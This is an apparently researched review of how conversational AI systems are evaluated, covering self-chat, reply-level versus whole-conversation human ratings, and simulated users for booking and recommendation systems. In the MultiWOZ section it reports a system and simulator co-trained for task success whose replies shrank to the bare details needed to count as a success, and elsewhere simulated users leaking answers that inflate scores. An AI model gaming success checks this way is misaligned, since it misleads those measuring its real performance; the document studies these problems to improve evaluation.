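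A 2017 negotiation experiment by Lewis and colleagues, as recounted by Sanders and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Chatbots that drove a harder bargain made people walk away without a deal more often. But when such a chatbot negotiated with an ordinary one, the two reached a deal more often than two ordinary chatbots did. A tester counting deals would therefore have ranked the strategies in one order with human partners and in the opposite order with chatbot partners.

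### Language models in self-chat

Duan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *BotChat*, applied self-chat to fourteen language models from 2023. Each model received the first two messages of a real conversation, with the instruction to talk like a human and keep it short, and wrote both sides up to the sixteenth message. GPT-4 then judged the results under three protocols:

- **UniEval:** the judge reads one conversation, decides whether a machine took part, and if so names the first message that gives it away. The conversation passes at length *N* if no such message occurs among the first *N*.
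- **PairEval:** the judge compares the conversation with one that GPT-4 wrote from the same opening and decides which of them, if either, seems machine-made. Each pair goes to the judge in both orders.
- **GTEval:** the judge compares the conversation with the real one that followed the same opening, after the tester has cut both to the same length.

UniEval and GTEval ranked the best models in the same order at matching lengths and differed slightly on the weaker ones. Duan and colleagues report that all three protocols led to much the same conclusions. However, the protocols could easily share the same errors, because they all used self-chats and had the same judge decide which conversation seemed human. On a difficult set of comparisons, GPT-4 gave the same verdict as human readers 65.74% of the time.

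The question also put some good assistants at a disadvantage. Claude 2 did worst of the commercial models because it kept writing like an assistant, averaging 197 tokens (word fragments) per message, while GPT-4 averaged 30.5. A user who wanted a thorough answer might have preferred Claude 2.

Pass rates fell quickly as conversations grew longer. At sixteen messages, just over 65% of GPT-4's conversations still passed, compared with 55% for Vicuna-13B and 36% for InternLM-20B. Some fall is inevitable, because a conversation that fails at four messages also fails at sixteen. But a steady failure rate does not explain the gap between the larger and smaller InternLM models, which grew from 1.5 points at four messages to 29 at sixteen. If each model had a constant chance of failing per message, pass rates of 36% and 7% at sixteen messages would imply a gap of about 18 points at four. The smaller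 model's faults must therefore have come mostly later, when more of the history was its own writing.

Many of those late faults were loops, in which a model repeats itself indefinitely. By the sixteenth message, 46% of Qwen-14B's English self-chats and more than 86% of its Chinese ones had entered a loop. For GPT-4, the figure was about 5% in English and between 8% and 23% in Chinese. Under the two comparative protocols, a looping conversation automatically lost to one that did not loop. A low score due to looping is weaker evidence about an assistant's conversations with people if a person would often have broken the loop by changing the subject.

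Newer models also drift when they talk to themselves, though not necessarily into loops. In 2025 Anthropic connected two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts. Between 90 and 100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness and philosophy, according to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*. The researcher who ran them recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that they moved on to escalating expressions of gratitude and then to something like spiritual bliss. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes this to a tiny bias that accumulates because each copy's replies influence the other's.

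Ko and Geiping (2026) studied this drift more systematically in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. They had language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against themselves or each other, and converted each message into numbers that represent its content and style. In self-chat, each model settled into its own way of talking, even without assigned sides. When two different models debated, their final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself.

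Ko and Geiping found that GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way and its partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. They measured style and opinions, not quality, so their results don't show how often a change of partner would reverse a ranking. The results do show that the partner affects some current models much more than others, and unequal effects don't cancel out when models are compared. Testers also need many conversations per pair to measure such tendencies, because individual conversations vary widely, as *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found for agreement between models.

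Giving the two sides different roles helps, but not always enough. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had one language model act for a customer and another for a seller of hotel rooms, cars or supplies. In 5 to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model, one side abandoned its role and began to talk like the other, usually after seven or more turns. The customer did this more often than the seller. Telling the customer that the seller's revenue was not its concern made the problem rarer but did not eliminate it. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal, so a test that checked only whether a deal was made would have missed most of these failures. By contrast, *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) found that two copies of one model, acting as designer and programmer of a small game, could work together without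 echoing each other as long as their instructions kept the roles distinct.

Two models can succeed in a conversation without adapting to each other as people do. In a reference game, one player describes an item so that the other can pick it out. Over repeated rounds, human pairs shorten their descriptions and settle on names of their own, so "the tall one with the bent arm" might become "bendy". The model pairs in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) succeeded without doing either, and their wording overlapped just as much when the two had no shared history. A system can therefore do well with another model without ever having to follow a partner's shortened descriptions.

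## Human raters scoring the same chatbots both ways

Self-chat changes who a chatbot talks to. Whether scoring single replies or whole conversations affects the results is a separate question, and answering it requires people to judge the same chatbots both ways. Smith and colleagues did this with five rating methods and four chatbots. The chatbots date from 2021 or earlier, so their quality is now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment still shows how much a verdict can depend on the rating method.

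The reference chatbot was BlenderBot, from Facebook's research lab, in a version with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). It learned first from Reddit and then, in a second stage called fine-tuning, from dialogues collected for training chatbots. Its replies had to be at least 20 tokens long. Each of the other three chatbots differed from it in one respect. One had no minimum length and wrote shorter replies, one had only 90 million parameters, and one had not been fine-tuned. Smith and colleagues chose such similar chatbots to make the differences hard to detect.

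Workers either chatted with one chatbot, marking its replies and giving a final rating, or chose between two chatbots' replies as they went. Outside readers used ACUTE-EVAL to compare the chatbots' conversations with people and their self-chats, in which a chatbot talks to itself. The judges said which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, which seemed more human and which was more interesting.

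### Choosing replies and choosing conversations

The table shows how often the reference chatbot won on the question about preference. The first column of results counts every choice between two replies equally. For the second column, Smith and colleagues left out the first reply and awarded each conversation to the chatbot that won most of the other five choices.

| What differed | Replies, every choice counted | Replies, majority per conversation | Whole conversations with people | Whole self-chats |
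|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | 63% | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Model size | 48% | 49% | 56% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 93% | 70% | 66% |

Comparing whole conversations showed the effect of reply length more clearly, while choosing between replies showed the effect of fine-tuning more clearly. Neither method showed much difference between the large and small models.

The majority column makes choosing between replies look more sensitive than it is. With the first reply excluded, the reference chatbot won 67% of the single choices in the length comparison. A chatbot that wins 67% of independent choices will win the majority of five about 80% of the time, so the percentage rises without any new evidence. The majority figure also rests on fewer results, because each conversation counts once instead of five times. Smith and colleagues found that this way of counting needed more conversations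 to reach statistical significance, and they did not use it when they estimated labour.

The comparisons averaged 231 choices between replies, from about 38 conversations, so the margin of error on the 49% in the size comparison is about 16 percentage points. For whole conversations, with an average of 324 choices, the margin is about 5 points. Chance could easily explain the difference between 74% and 77%, or between 49% and 56%, but not the difference between 93% and 70%.

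### Why neither level won throughout

Smith and colleagues suggest that reply length stands out when workers compare two whole conversations side by side. In a single exchange, a short reply is sometimes better, and workers who picked short replies gave reasons such as "simple", "short" and "direct". Length made much less difference when workers saw only one chatbot at a time. For this setup, Smith and colleagues calculated win rates by drawing repeated samples of ratings for each chatbot. The reference chatbot's win rate was 55% from marks for individual replies and 58% from final ratings.

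The chatbot without fine-tuning had a different weakness. Its replies often did not fit what the other person had just said, which people notice at once during a conversation but may miss when reading a finished one. The two methods differed most on which chatbot seemed more human. The reference chatbot won 93% of conversations when participants chose between replies, but only 54% when readers compared whole human-chatbot conversations, which is not clearly different from chance.

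However, this explanation concerns who judges rather than the level of scoring. Participants chose between replies, while outside readers chose between conversations. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) had experts judge replies in 60 conversations that the participants had already judged. The experts and participants agreed only moderately, at 0.44 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the gap between 93% and 54% may therefore come from the change of judge.

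The workers who chatted with one chatbot allow a fairer comparison, because the same person scored both the replies and the conversation. Their final ratings separated the chatbots better than their reply marks did on all three questions and in all three comparisons. On which chatbot seemed more human, for example, the large model beat the small one 52% of the time by reply marks and 66% by final ratings. But the final rating had five steps and the reply mark only two, which Smith and colleagues think may have made the reply marks less sensitive. Workers also gave both scores in the same session, so one may have influenced the other.

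### Replacing the person with a copy

When whole conversations were scored, the reference chatbot won all three comparisons on all three questions, both with human partners and in self-chat. Its win rates in the two settings typically differed by about 5 percentage points, with no overall tendency in either direction. Differences of that size are within sampling error.

The exception was interestingness in the length comparison. The reference chatbot won 85% of the time when both chatbots had talked with people, but 73% when they had talked to themselves. The drop is unlikely to be chance, even allowing for nine comparisons, and its cause is unclear. In self-chat both speakers follow the same length rule, so a reader compares a conversation of only longer messages with one of only shorter messages. That should make length more noticeable, which fits the rise from 77% to 82% on preference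 but not the fall on interestingness.

Self-chat did not reverse any winner here, although it had done so with the Hugging Face model in the ACUTE-EVAL study. A likely reason is that the four chatbots were so similar that self-chat affected them all in much the same way.

### Early and late replies

Workers' choices between replies changed as the conversation went on. In the length comparison, the reference chatbot's share of choices rose from 40% on the first reply to 72% on the sixth, and in the fine-tuning comparison it rose from 70% to 89%. Against the small model, the reference chatbot won only 26% of choices on the first reply and between 38% and 62% on later ones, with no steady trend. Smith and colleagues attribute the low first score to the small model opening more often with "Hi" or "Hello", which suits a conversation that always began with "Hi!" from the worker.

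Marks from conversations with a single chatbot are more informative about faults that grow as a conversation continues, because the history contains only that chatbot's replies. On preference, workers approved of 67% of first replies from both the reference chatbot and the one without fine-tuning. By the sixth reply, approval was 70% for the reference chatbot and 46% for the other. A single-turn test of opening replies, scored the same way, would have rated the two as equal. Rating later replies in live conversations was enough to find the difference, without scoring whole conversations. The decline did not appear clearly on the other two questions.

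Smith and colleagues also used the reply marks to predict the final rating, and marks for later replies generally counted for more. They suggest this may be a recency bias, the tendency known from psychology to give endings extra weight. If so, a chatbot that starts badly and recovers will get a better final rating than one that starts well and deteriorates, even if their replies are equally good on average. Another possible explanation, which the calculation cannot rule out, is that a worker already has an opinion of the chatbot by the sixth reply, and that this opinion affects both the last mark and the final rating.

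### How much rating is needed

Smith and colleagues estimated how many hours of work each method needed to reach a statistically significant result, and the order of the methods roughly followed the win rates. A simple calculation from those win rates, treating choices as independent and leaving out the first reply, gives a rough estimate of the number of choices needed. The length comparison would take about 33 choices between replies or 13 between whole conversations. The fine-tuning comparison would take about 10 between replies or 24 between conversations. The size comparison would take about 2,400 or 270, though these two estimates are very uncertain because both win rates are so close to 50%.

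The two kinds of choice took similar amounts of time. The average comparison took 5.73 hours of work for choices between replies (roughly a minute and a half per choice) and 6.03 hours for choices between conversations (a little over a minute per choice). Readers also need finished conversations to compare, but these can be reused. Twenty conversations from each of two chatbots make 400 possible pairs. However, the result then depends on a few conversations, which may not be typical.

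Raters took 4.39 hours per chatbot to chat with one chatbot, mark its replies and rate it at the end. These scores depended heavily on the day, so Smith and colleagues tested all four chatbots at the same time. When they divided the data into blocks of 45 minutes' work, win rates from final ratings varied by 14 to 16 points between blocks, compared with 6 to 9 points for choices between self-chats.

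They also averaged reply marks with final ratings, which reached significance a little faster than final ratings alone, provided the final ratings had five or ten times the weight of the reply marks. Mixing one choice between replies with every five between self-chats gave win rates of 80%, 54% and 69% on preference, so the mixture kept little of the advantage that choosing between replies had in the fine-tuning comparison.

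### What the pairwise design leaves out

All the reply scores in this experiment came from live conversations. They cannot show how a single-turn test on fixed contexts would have done.

When workers chose between the two chatbots' replies, only the preferred replies stayed in the shared history, which removes faults that would otherwise build up. The hotel assistant that keeps asking about the budget would lose the choice the second time it asked, and its question would disappear from the conversation. Liu and colleagues checked whether winning one choice helped a chatbot win the next and found no consistent sign that it did. But their check does not show how well the losing chatbot would have done if its rejected replies had stayed in the history.

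Smith and colleagues also assumed in advance that the reference chatbot was better and, to raise its win rate, chose which replies to include and how to combine them. Liu and colleagues object that testers often do not know beforehand which chatbot is better. This objection matters most for the comparison of model sizes. If the small chatbot was just as good, the method that gave 49% was right, and the one that gave 56% was slightly misleading rather than more sensitive.

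Liu and colleagues decided how much data to collect before they knew the results. They tested four chatbots built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in 1,037 conversations. They compared only two methods, both for rating single replies. In the first, workers had to pick the better of two replies, while in the second they could approve both, one or neither. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference required 196 replies with the forced choice and 667 with the free choice.

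The forced choice was cheaper but may exaggerate differences, because workers must pick a winner even when the replies are equally good. One chatbot beat another by 62% to 38% when workers had to choose. When they could approve both, the approval rates were 57% and 51% in one version of the test and 54% and 48% in another, and neither difference was significant. Workers also favoured whichever reply came first on the screen, choosing it 55% of the time and the other 49%. The order was random, so this adds noise but does not systematically favour one chatbot.

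Rating one chatbot at a time worked worst. Workers approved of 94% of the smallest model's replies and 83 to 87% of the other models' replies, although the smallest model had lost to its larger counterpart in every direct comparison. Workers rated only 11 to 13 conversations per chatbot, so a few workers who approved of everything could have changed the ranking.

### Repetition

The standard reason for testing whole conversations is to catch repetition, but Smith and colleagues' chatbots had little opportunity to repeat themselves. The published self-chat settings block any three-token sequence that has already appeared in the conversation. An earlier experiment shows how much difference such a block can make.

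*What makes a good conversation?*, by See, Roller and colleagues (2019), tested 28 versions of a simple chatbot. More than 100 people chatted with each version for six turns and rated it on several scales. In the basic version, about 47% of two-word sequences repeated something from the chatbot's earlier messages, compared with about 5% for people. Penalising repetition brought this below 1% and raised the rating for how engaging the chatbot was from 2.29 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 4. People scored 3.04, so this one change closed about 70% of the gap.

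The experiment shows that repetition can ruin a conversation. See and colleagues did not collect ratings of single replies, so the experiment does not show how much of the repetition a rater of single replies would have missed. A rater who could read the chatbot's earlier messages might well have noticed it.

Other qualities are harder to judge from one reply. The most engaging version asked a question in about 66% of its replies, and a single reply cannot show whether a chatbot asks too many. Even asking people directly after the conversation was not a very sensitive test. When a version asked questions in 99.5% of its replies, only 11.9% of people said it asked too many, though its engagingness rating was lower, at 2.74 instead of 2.99.

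See and colleagues also found that ratings and side-by-side comparisons gave different results, even though both judged whole conversations. Three versions of a chatbot that used rarer words were rated between 2.81 and 2.94 for being interesting, about the same as the 2.84 for a version that did not. In side-by-side comparisons, readers preferred all three to that version, choosing them 56%, 76% and 84% of the time. The one chosen 56% of the time had the lowest rating of the four. See and colleagues suspect that people had partly rated how interesting the task was, which is the same for every chatbot and so doesn't affect a direct comparison.

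### Counting particular faults

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compared scoring single replies with scoring whole conversations, using longer conversations and the same kind of judge throughout. Students held 400 conversations, averaging 30 messages each, with four chatbots, and outside readers then rated them. For eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and overall quality, the readers rated every reply from 1 to 5, rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5, or compared two conversations.

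Four chatbots make six pairs, so scoring them on eight qualities gives 48 comparisons. The table shows how many of these found a difference significant at the 5% level with 32 conversations per chatbot, and how much time readers needed.

| Method | Pairs separated on overall quality | Differences found on all eight qualities | Minutes per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating every reply | 4 of 6 | 26 of 48 | 19.9 |
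| Rating the whole conversation | 1 of 6 | 18 of 48 | 2.8 |
| Comparing two conversations | 1 of 6 | 6 of 48 | 4.4 |

Rating replies was more sensitive here, whereas the final rating did better in Smith and colleagues' experiment. The studies' designs probably explain much of this difference. Smith and colleagues collected six yes-or-no marks per conversation, while Finch and colleagues collected about fifteen five-point ratings, and averaging more and finer ratings removes more noise.

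Rating single replies may take less extra time than it appears to. Readers rated each of eight qualities in a separate task, so if the tasks took equally long, rating the replies for overall quality alone would take about two and a half minutes. Rating a whole conversation on all eight qualities takes about as long. Finch and colleagues nevertheless suggest that whole-conversation ratings may be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality. They recommend adding their own method, ABC-Eval, to find out what is wrong with a chatbot.

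In ABC-Eval, trained readers label whether each reply shows a behaviour such as stating a false fact or contradicting something the chatbot said earlier. Labels for false facts separated the chatbots in all six pairs, and labels for self-contradiction did so in five. General ratings of consistency separated two pairs, whether readers rated single replies or whole conversations. Labels for contradicting the user separated only one pair, possibly because the chatbots did this about equally often. Labelling the final set of behaviours took 15.2 minutes per conversation. Each label applies to a single reply, but readers need to know the earlier conversation to give some of them.

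In a pilot by Finch and colleagues, two of the six chatbots could produce reasonable single replies, but students gave them average ratings of only 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5 after whole conversations. One of the two had reported leading results for empathetic responses. When a student asked it what it did for work, it answered "I am sure you will do great!" That reply is bad even on its own, but the earlier tests could miss such failures because they did not put the chatbot in the situations that arise in conversation with a person.

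### Tests with newer models

Newer studies have retested parts of these findings, but none of those below had people score the same current chatbots both by reply and by conversation. They have focused most on the change over turns.

Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had 38 people judge replies from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, which is no longer current. The conversation was a 23-turn negotiation exercise in which the user's side followed a script. At each turn, participants chose between the model's reply and a human writer's, and they later rated both. The model's overall quality ratings fell behind the writer's by 0.029 points per turn on a five-point scale, or about 0.6 points over the exercise. But the share of people who preferred the model's reply showed no significant trend. It varied from 5% to 68% between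 turns, which would make a gradual decline hard to see. Whether quality appears to fall over a conversation can therefore depend on whether people rate replies or choose between them.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) reports the opposite trend for nine newer models, with scores rising as the conversation goes on. The judge was a language model, and it exaggerated the rise compared with the ratings five people gave to 59 of the replies. These people could see the judge's scores while rating, so the true disagreement may be larger. *Enjoy Your Talk* advises against reporting scores from late turns alone when a language model is the judge.

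The trend is downward again for tool-using agents. In *ToolTurns* (2026), every agent had lower success scores on both follow-up requests than on the first. The judge was again a language model, and its verdicts on success agreed substantially with people's. The ranking of the agents depended heavily on what the judge scored, with a rank correlation of only 0.23 between its ratings of dialogue quality and the share of dialogues the agents completed.

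Scoring single replies instead of whole conversations made less difference in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026). A language model scored each reply given only the user's previous message, and the average of these scores closely tracked the model's scores for whole conversations. However, a judge without the earlier messages cannot tell when they make a harmless-looking reply dangerous.

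## Task-oriented systems tested on recorded dialogues and on simulated users

The chatbots compared so far had no task to complete, so people had to say which ones they preferred. A program can check whether a system that books hotels or trains has met its goal, but for years developers tested such systems mainly by comparing their replies with recorded ones. Much of this work used MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 dialogues in which people played both the customer and the booking assistant.

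### When the recorded user no longer fits

*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how replayed customer messages can stop fitting the conversation. In the recorded dialogue, the assistant asks a customer who wants an Indian restaurant about the price range, and the customer says that expensive would be great. If the system under test instead asks which part of town the customer prefers, which is just as sensible, the next recorded message is still about price, and the system has to continue from that reply.

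A tester can keep the history coherent by using the recorded assistant's replies at every turn. But then the system's own replies don't affect later turns, and each is still compared with the single reply that one person gave. A common measure, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a reply shares with the recorded one. The system MTTOD averaged 19.47 out of 100, yet 4,686 of its 7,372 replies scored below 1. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign of mismatched dialogues. But many of those replies might have scored almost nothing anyway, because a good short reply can easily share no four-word sequence with the recorded one.

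### A user with a goal and an agenda

A simulated user can answer the question the system actually asked. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known design from before language models. Its simulated user has a goal made up of constraints and requests. In the paper's example, the constraints are a bar, beer and a central location, and the requests are the bar's name, address and phone number.

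The agenda is a stack of things to say, with the most urgent on top. It starts with the three constraints, followed by the three requests and a goodbye. At each turn the simulator takes one or more items off the top and says them. In this example, it takes two items on the first turn and asks for a bar serving beer.

The system mistakenly offers a wine bar and asks about the price range. In response, the simulator puts a correction to the drink on top of the agenda, adds the constraint "cheap" to its goal and places that constraint just below the correction. It takes only the top item and asks for beer. When the system asks for confirmation, the simulator puts "yes" on top and takes three items at once, confirming the beer and asking for something cheap in the town centre. The system then suggests Murphy's on Main Square. This answers the requests for the name and address, so the simulator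 removes them from the agenda, leaving only the phone number request and the goodbye.

Chance enters at two points. The number of items taken per turn is random and usually small. Each part of the system's message also triggers one addition to the agenda, with probabilities that multiply:

P(additions | message, goal) = ∏ᵢ P(addition *i* | part *i* of the message, goal)

Treating the parts separately leaves so few probabilities that a developer can set them by hand when there are no recorded dialogues to learn from. This may be why people often call the design rule-based. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, consider that label wrong because the framework is probabilistic.

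Schatzmann and colleagues trained a tourist-information system on simulated dialogues, then had 40 people try it. The system recommended a correct venue in 145 of 160 dialogues, even though its speech recogniser got about 30% of the words wrong. The simulator was therefore good enough to train a useful system. But people tried only that system, so the experiment could not show whether the simulator would rank several systems the way people would.

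### Good components in poor systems

*Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) compares sixteen systems, all now obsolete, on MultiWOZ tasks using an agenda-based simulator. Some had four components in sequence, which interpreted the user's message, tracked what the user wanted, chose an action and put it into words. Others merged some or all of these steps. The simulator used 1,000 user goals. A dialogue succeeded if, within 20 turns, the user received all the requested information and an offer that met every constraint.

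The table compares four trackers, the components that record what the user wants. The middle column shows how often each tracker's record was completely correct on recorded dialogues. The last column shows how many tasks a system completed with each tracker when the system's other components stayed the same.

| Tracker | Records fully correct | Tasks completed with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
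| COMER | 48.8% | 17.3% |
| TRADE | 48.6% | 22.4% |
| SUMBT | 46.7% | 27.8% |
| MDBT | 15.6% | 18.8% |

TRADE, the most accurate tracker, produced the least successful system, though the difference between its system and MDBT's could be due to chance. SUMBT's lead over TRADE is more reliable. It also appeared with a different component for producing replies, when the SUMBT system completed 40.4% of tasks and the TRADE system completed 30.8%. Takanobu and colleagues suspect errors in the labels used as the correct answers on recorded dialogues.

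The components that put actions into words differed even more. One had a BLEU score of 51.6, and the other, which copied suitable sentences from MultiWOZ, had 33.1. But the system completed 80.9% of its tasks with the copied sentences and 43.0% with the higher-scoring component. Takanobu and colleagues conclude that leaving out or adding details probably matters more than wording. The copied sentences may also have had an advantage because the simulator was built on the same collection and might have interpreted them unusually accurately. People did not try the system with the higher-scoring component, so this explanation is untested.

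These reversals aren't quite conflicts between reply-level and conversation-level scores, because the accuracy of a tracker's record doesn't rate a reply and BLEU only measures a reply's similarity to one recorded reply. Takanobu and colleagues also report single-turn success rates, which are closer to what a user cares about, and these mostly agreed with the simulations. Three components that wrote replies from the tracker's record had single-turn success rates of 61%, 69% and 79%. Systems that used them, and were otherwise identical, completed 19%, 34% and 48% of tasks. Two systems that did everything in one model had single-turn rates of 45% and 60%, and completed 12% and 49% of tasks. The order within each group stayed the same, but the single-turn rates overestimated success in whole conversations, usually by a wide margin.

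One reason is that errors carry over from one turn to the next. In one simulated dialogue, a system missed the price range the user had given, so its record of the request was wrong, and the simulator kept asking for a postcode that it never received. Such errors have more chances to occur in longer tasks. The best system completed 87% of tasks that involved one kind of booking or enquiry, 78% of those with two and 69% of those with three. Three of the nine systems in this test completed no tasks with three.

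Which system ranked higher could also depend on the mix of tasks. One system scored higher than another on tasks with two kinds of booking or enquiry (59% against 34%), but lower on tasks with one kind (55% against 65%) and with three (0% against 12%).

### The same systems with people

Takanobu and colleagues then had 100 paid workers try each of five systems. The table shows success rates with the simulator and with people. LaRL is the most successful of the three components that write replies from the tracker's record.

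| System | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate components | 80.9% | 62% |
| One model for everything (DAMD) | 48.5% | 23% |
| Separate understanding and tracking, replies by LaRL | 47.7% | 23% |
| SUMBT, replies by LaRL | 40.4% | 14% |
| SUMBT, actions by hand-written rules | 27.8% | 27% |

The same system came first with simulated users and with people, but the rest of the two rankings matched poorly. The system that came last with simulated users came second with people, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.36. Some of the mismatch may be chance, since 27% and 23% are close for 100 people each. But the two systems with SUMBT differ by about 13 points in both columns, in opposite directions. A developer who had already chosen SUMBT and used the simulator to decide how to produce replies would probably have made the wrong choice.

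Takanobu and colleagues nevertheless consider simulation a valid alternative to human testing early in development. They cite correlations of 0.46 to 0.72 between simulated and human results, but they calculated a separate correlation for each system, so these figures don't measure how well the simulator ranks systems. They also acknowledge that the simulator greatly overestimates success with people. They suggest that both the simulator and the systems were limited by the dialogues in MultiWOZ, while people express themselves in more varied ways. That limitation doesn't explain why one system lost less than a point and three others lost about 25. The two tests also judged success differently, since a program checked the simulated dialogues, while the workers decided for themselves whether they had succeeded.

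### Was MultiWOZ solved?

By 2022 the leading systems had similar scores on MultiWOZ, and Cheng and colleagues suspected that the test was limiting the systems' progress. They replaced the recorded user with a language model trained on MultiWOZ to play the customer. Before each message, the model received the conversation so far and a list of the customer's unmet goals.

| System | Success with recorded user messages | Success with simulated users |
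|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |

All three systems did better with a simulated user that could react than on recorded dialogues, and UBAR overtook MTTOD. The change of leader means little, because both leads are small enough to be chance, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that the systems hardly differ. The overall rise is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of more coherent histories, which the second section treats formally, with the effect of a user whose style appeared in the systems' training data. Testing the systems with people could have separated these effects, but Cheng and colleagues did not do so.

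A program rated how well neighbouring messages fitted together. The score rose from about 83% with recorded user messages to about 97% with simulated ones. But the original dialogues between people scored only 93.1%, so the program apparently gives higher scores for predictability as well as coherence.

Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulator together, rewarding both when a task succeeded. The success rate rose to 97.1%, which led them to ask whether MultiWOZ was solved. At least part of the gain may have come from the two programs adapting to each other. Some replies shrank to little more than the details needed for the task to count as a success, such as a restaurant's name followed by "is" and its postcode.

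MultiWOZ became difficult again when Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, rebuilt it so that a system has to make real changes to a database, and checked the database's final state. A much newer language model completed between 45% and 67% of these tasks, depending on which prompted simulator played the user.

### When the simulated user gives away the answer

Simulated users can make conversational recommenders, which suggest films or books through dialogue, look better than they are. In the traditional test, a recommender reads part of a recorded conversation and must name the film that came up next. *Recall@10* is the share of correct films that appear among its first ten suggestions. In one recording, the user asked only for something to watch with friends, and the answer counted as correct was *Black Panther*.

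In *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on ReDial, a collection of recorded conversations about films. Combined with a tool that matched its answers to films, ChatGPT reached a Recall@10 of only 0.174. In 36 of 100 failures they examined, it had asked a clarifying question, which a recorded user cannot answer. They therefore built iEvaLM, in which a language model plays the user for up to five rounds. ChatGPT's Recall@10 rose to 0.440 in free conversation, and to 0.536 when it could only ask about predefined attributes or recommend. UniCRS, a specialised recommender, had scored higher than ChatGPT with recorded users, at 0.215, but rose to only 0.317 in free conversation.

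However, the simulated user's instructions contained the titles of the films that the recommender was supposed to find. Wang and colleagues compared the simulator with five people, and the simulator and the people ranked four recommenders in the same order. But the people had the same instructions, so the comparison could only show that the simulator resembled people who already knew the titles.

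In *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024) reran iEvaLM and found that sometimes the simulated user named the film, and sometimes the film's title already appeared in the recorded conversation that the simulation continued. The table shows results on ReDial for Recall@1, which counts only the first suggestion. The last column uses Zhu and colleagues' own simulator, which receives the film's attributes but not its title until the recommender has found the film.

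| Recommender | iEvaLM | iEvaLM, leaked successes excluded | Simulator without the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.220 | 0.044 | 0.209 |
| UniCRS | 0.219 | 0.029 | 0.073 |
| KBRD | 0.033 | 0.011 | 0.027 |
| BARCOR | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

Excluding leaked successes cut ChatGPT's score by 80%, but this overstates the inflation, because ChatGPT might have found some of those films without the leak. The last column is a better guide, as it shows scores with a simulated user that did not have the title. ChatGPT did almost as well as before, while UniCRS lost two thirds of its score, so the leak had made two very different recommenders look equal. The new simulator also changed how the user responded to small talk, so hiding the title may not account for all of the difference. It could also still name the film by accident, for example when listing the works of a favourite director.

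Zhu and colleagues also found that a large share of successful recommendations came in the first round, before the simulated user had said anything. In those cases, the test was meant to measure interaction but scored a single reply to a recorded history.

In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) gave simulated users goals such as finding a film from 2016 with Nicole Kidman, rather than a particular film, so the simulators had no title to reveal. They ranked nine older recommenders in several ways and used Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Spearman's, to compare each ranking with real users' satisfaction in 467 conversations. The correlation was 0.07 for Recall@1 on recorded dialogues and 0.78 for the number of accepted recommendations per turn in the real conversations, so a measure taken from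 whole conversations could track satisfaction well. In simulated conversations, the correlation for the same measure was much lower, at 0.37 with a language model as the user and 0.14 with an agenda-based simulator. With nine systems, either of these two correlations could be due to chance.

The agenda-based simulator gave its highest score to the recommender that real users had liked least. Removing the target film evidently doesn't make a simulated user selective. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that simulated users based on language models still tend to accept most suggestions, while real users reject nearly half.

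Simulated customers can also give too much away in service tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested several language-model simulators on a corrected version of Barres and colleagues' customer-service tasks. With earlier simulator designs, between 48% and 61% of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the simulator broke at least one rule. Some simulators revealed important information too early or gave in when the agent struggled. But these figures also include violations that didn't help the agent, such as formatting errors, so the share of undeserved successes was lower.

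Zheng and colleagues brought back the agenda to reduce such errors. A language model first updates a stack of pending goals and then writes the user's next message. This lowered the share of successes with a violation to 34%. In the shop tasks, the agent's success rate rose with all six language models that simulated the user, probably in part because the simulator dropped fewer goals, but in the airline tasks it fell with four of the six.

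The choice of language model for the simulator also mattered. With the standard simulator instructions, the same agent completed from 33% to 56% of the shop tasks depending on the model, a wider range than the 9 percentage points that *Lost in Simulation* found on the earlier τ-bench. A success rate with simulated users therefore means little unless the simulator's model and instructions are reported with it.

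### Good conversations that fail

Even with the same simulator, a system can rank high or low depending on the judge's criteria. *ToolTurns* (November 2026) tested nine language models on 2,620 problems that require looking up information through web services. In a typical conversation, the simulated user starts with a vague question about when the next big game is, specifies the Los Angeles Lakers only if the model asks, and later makes two follow-up requests.

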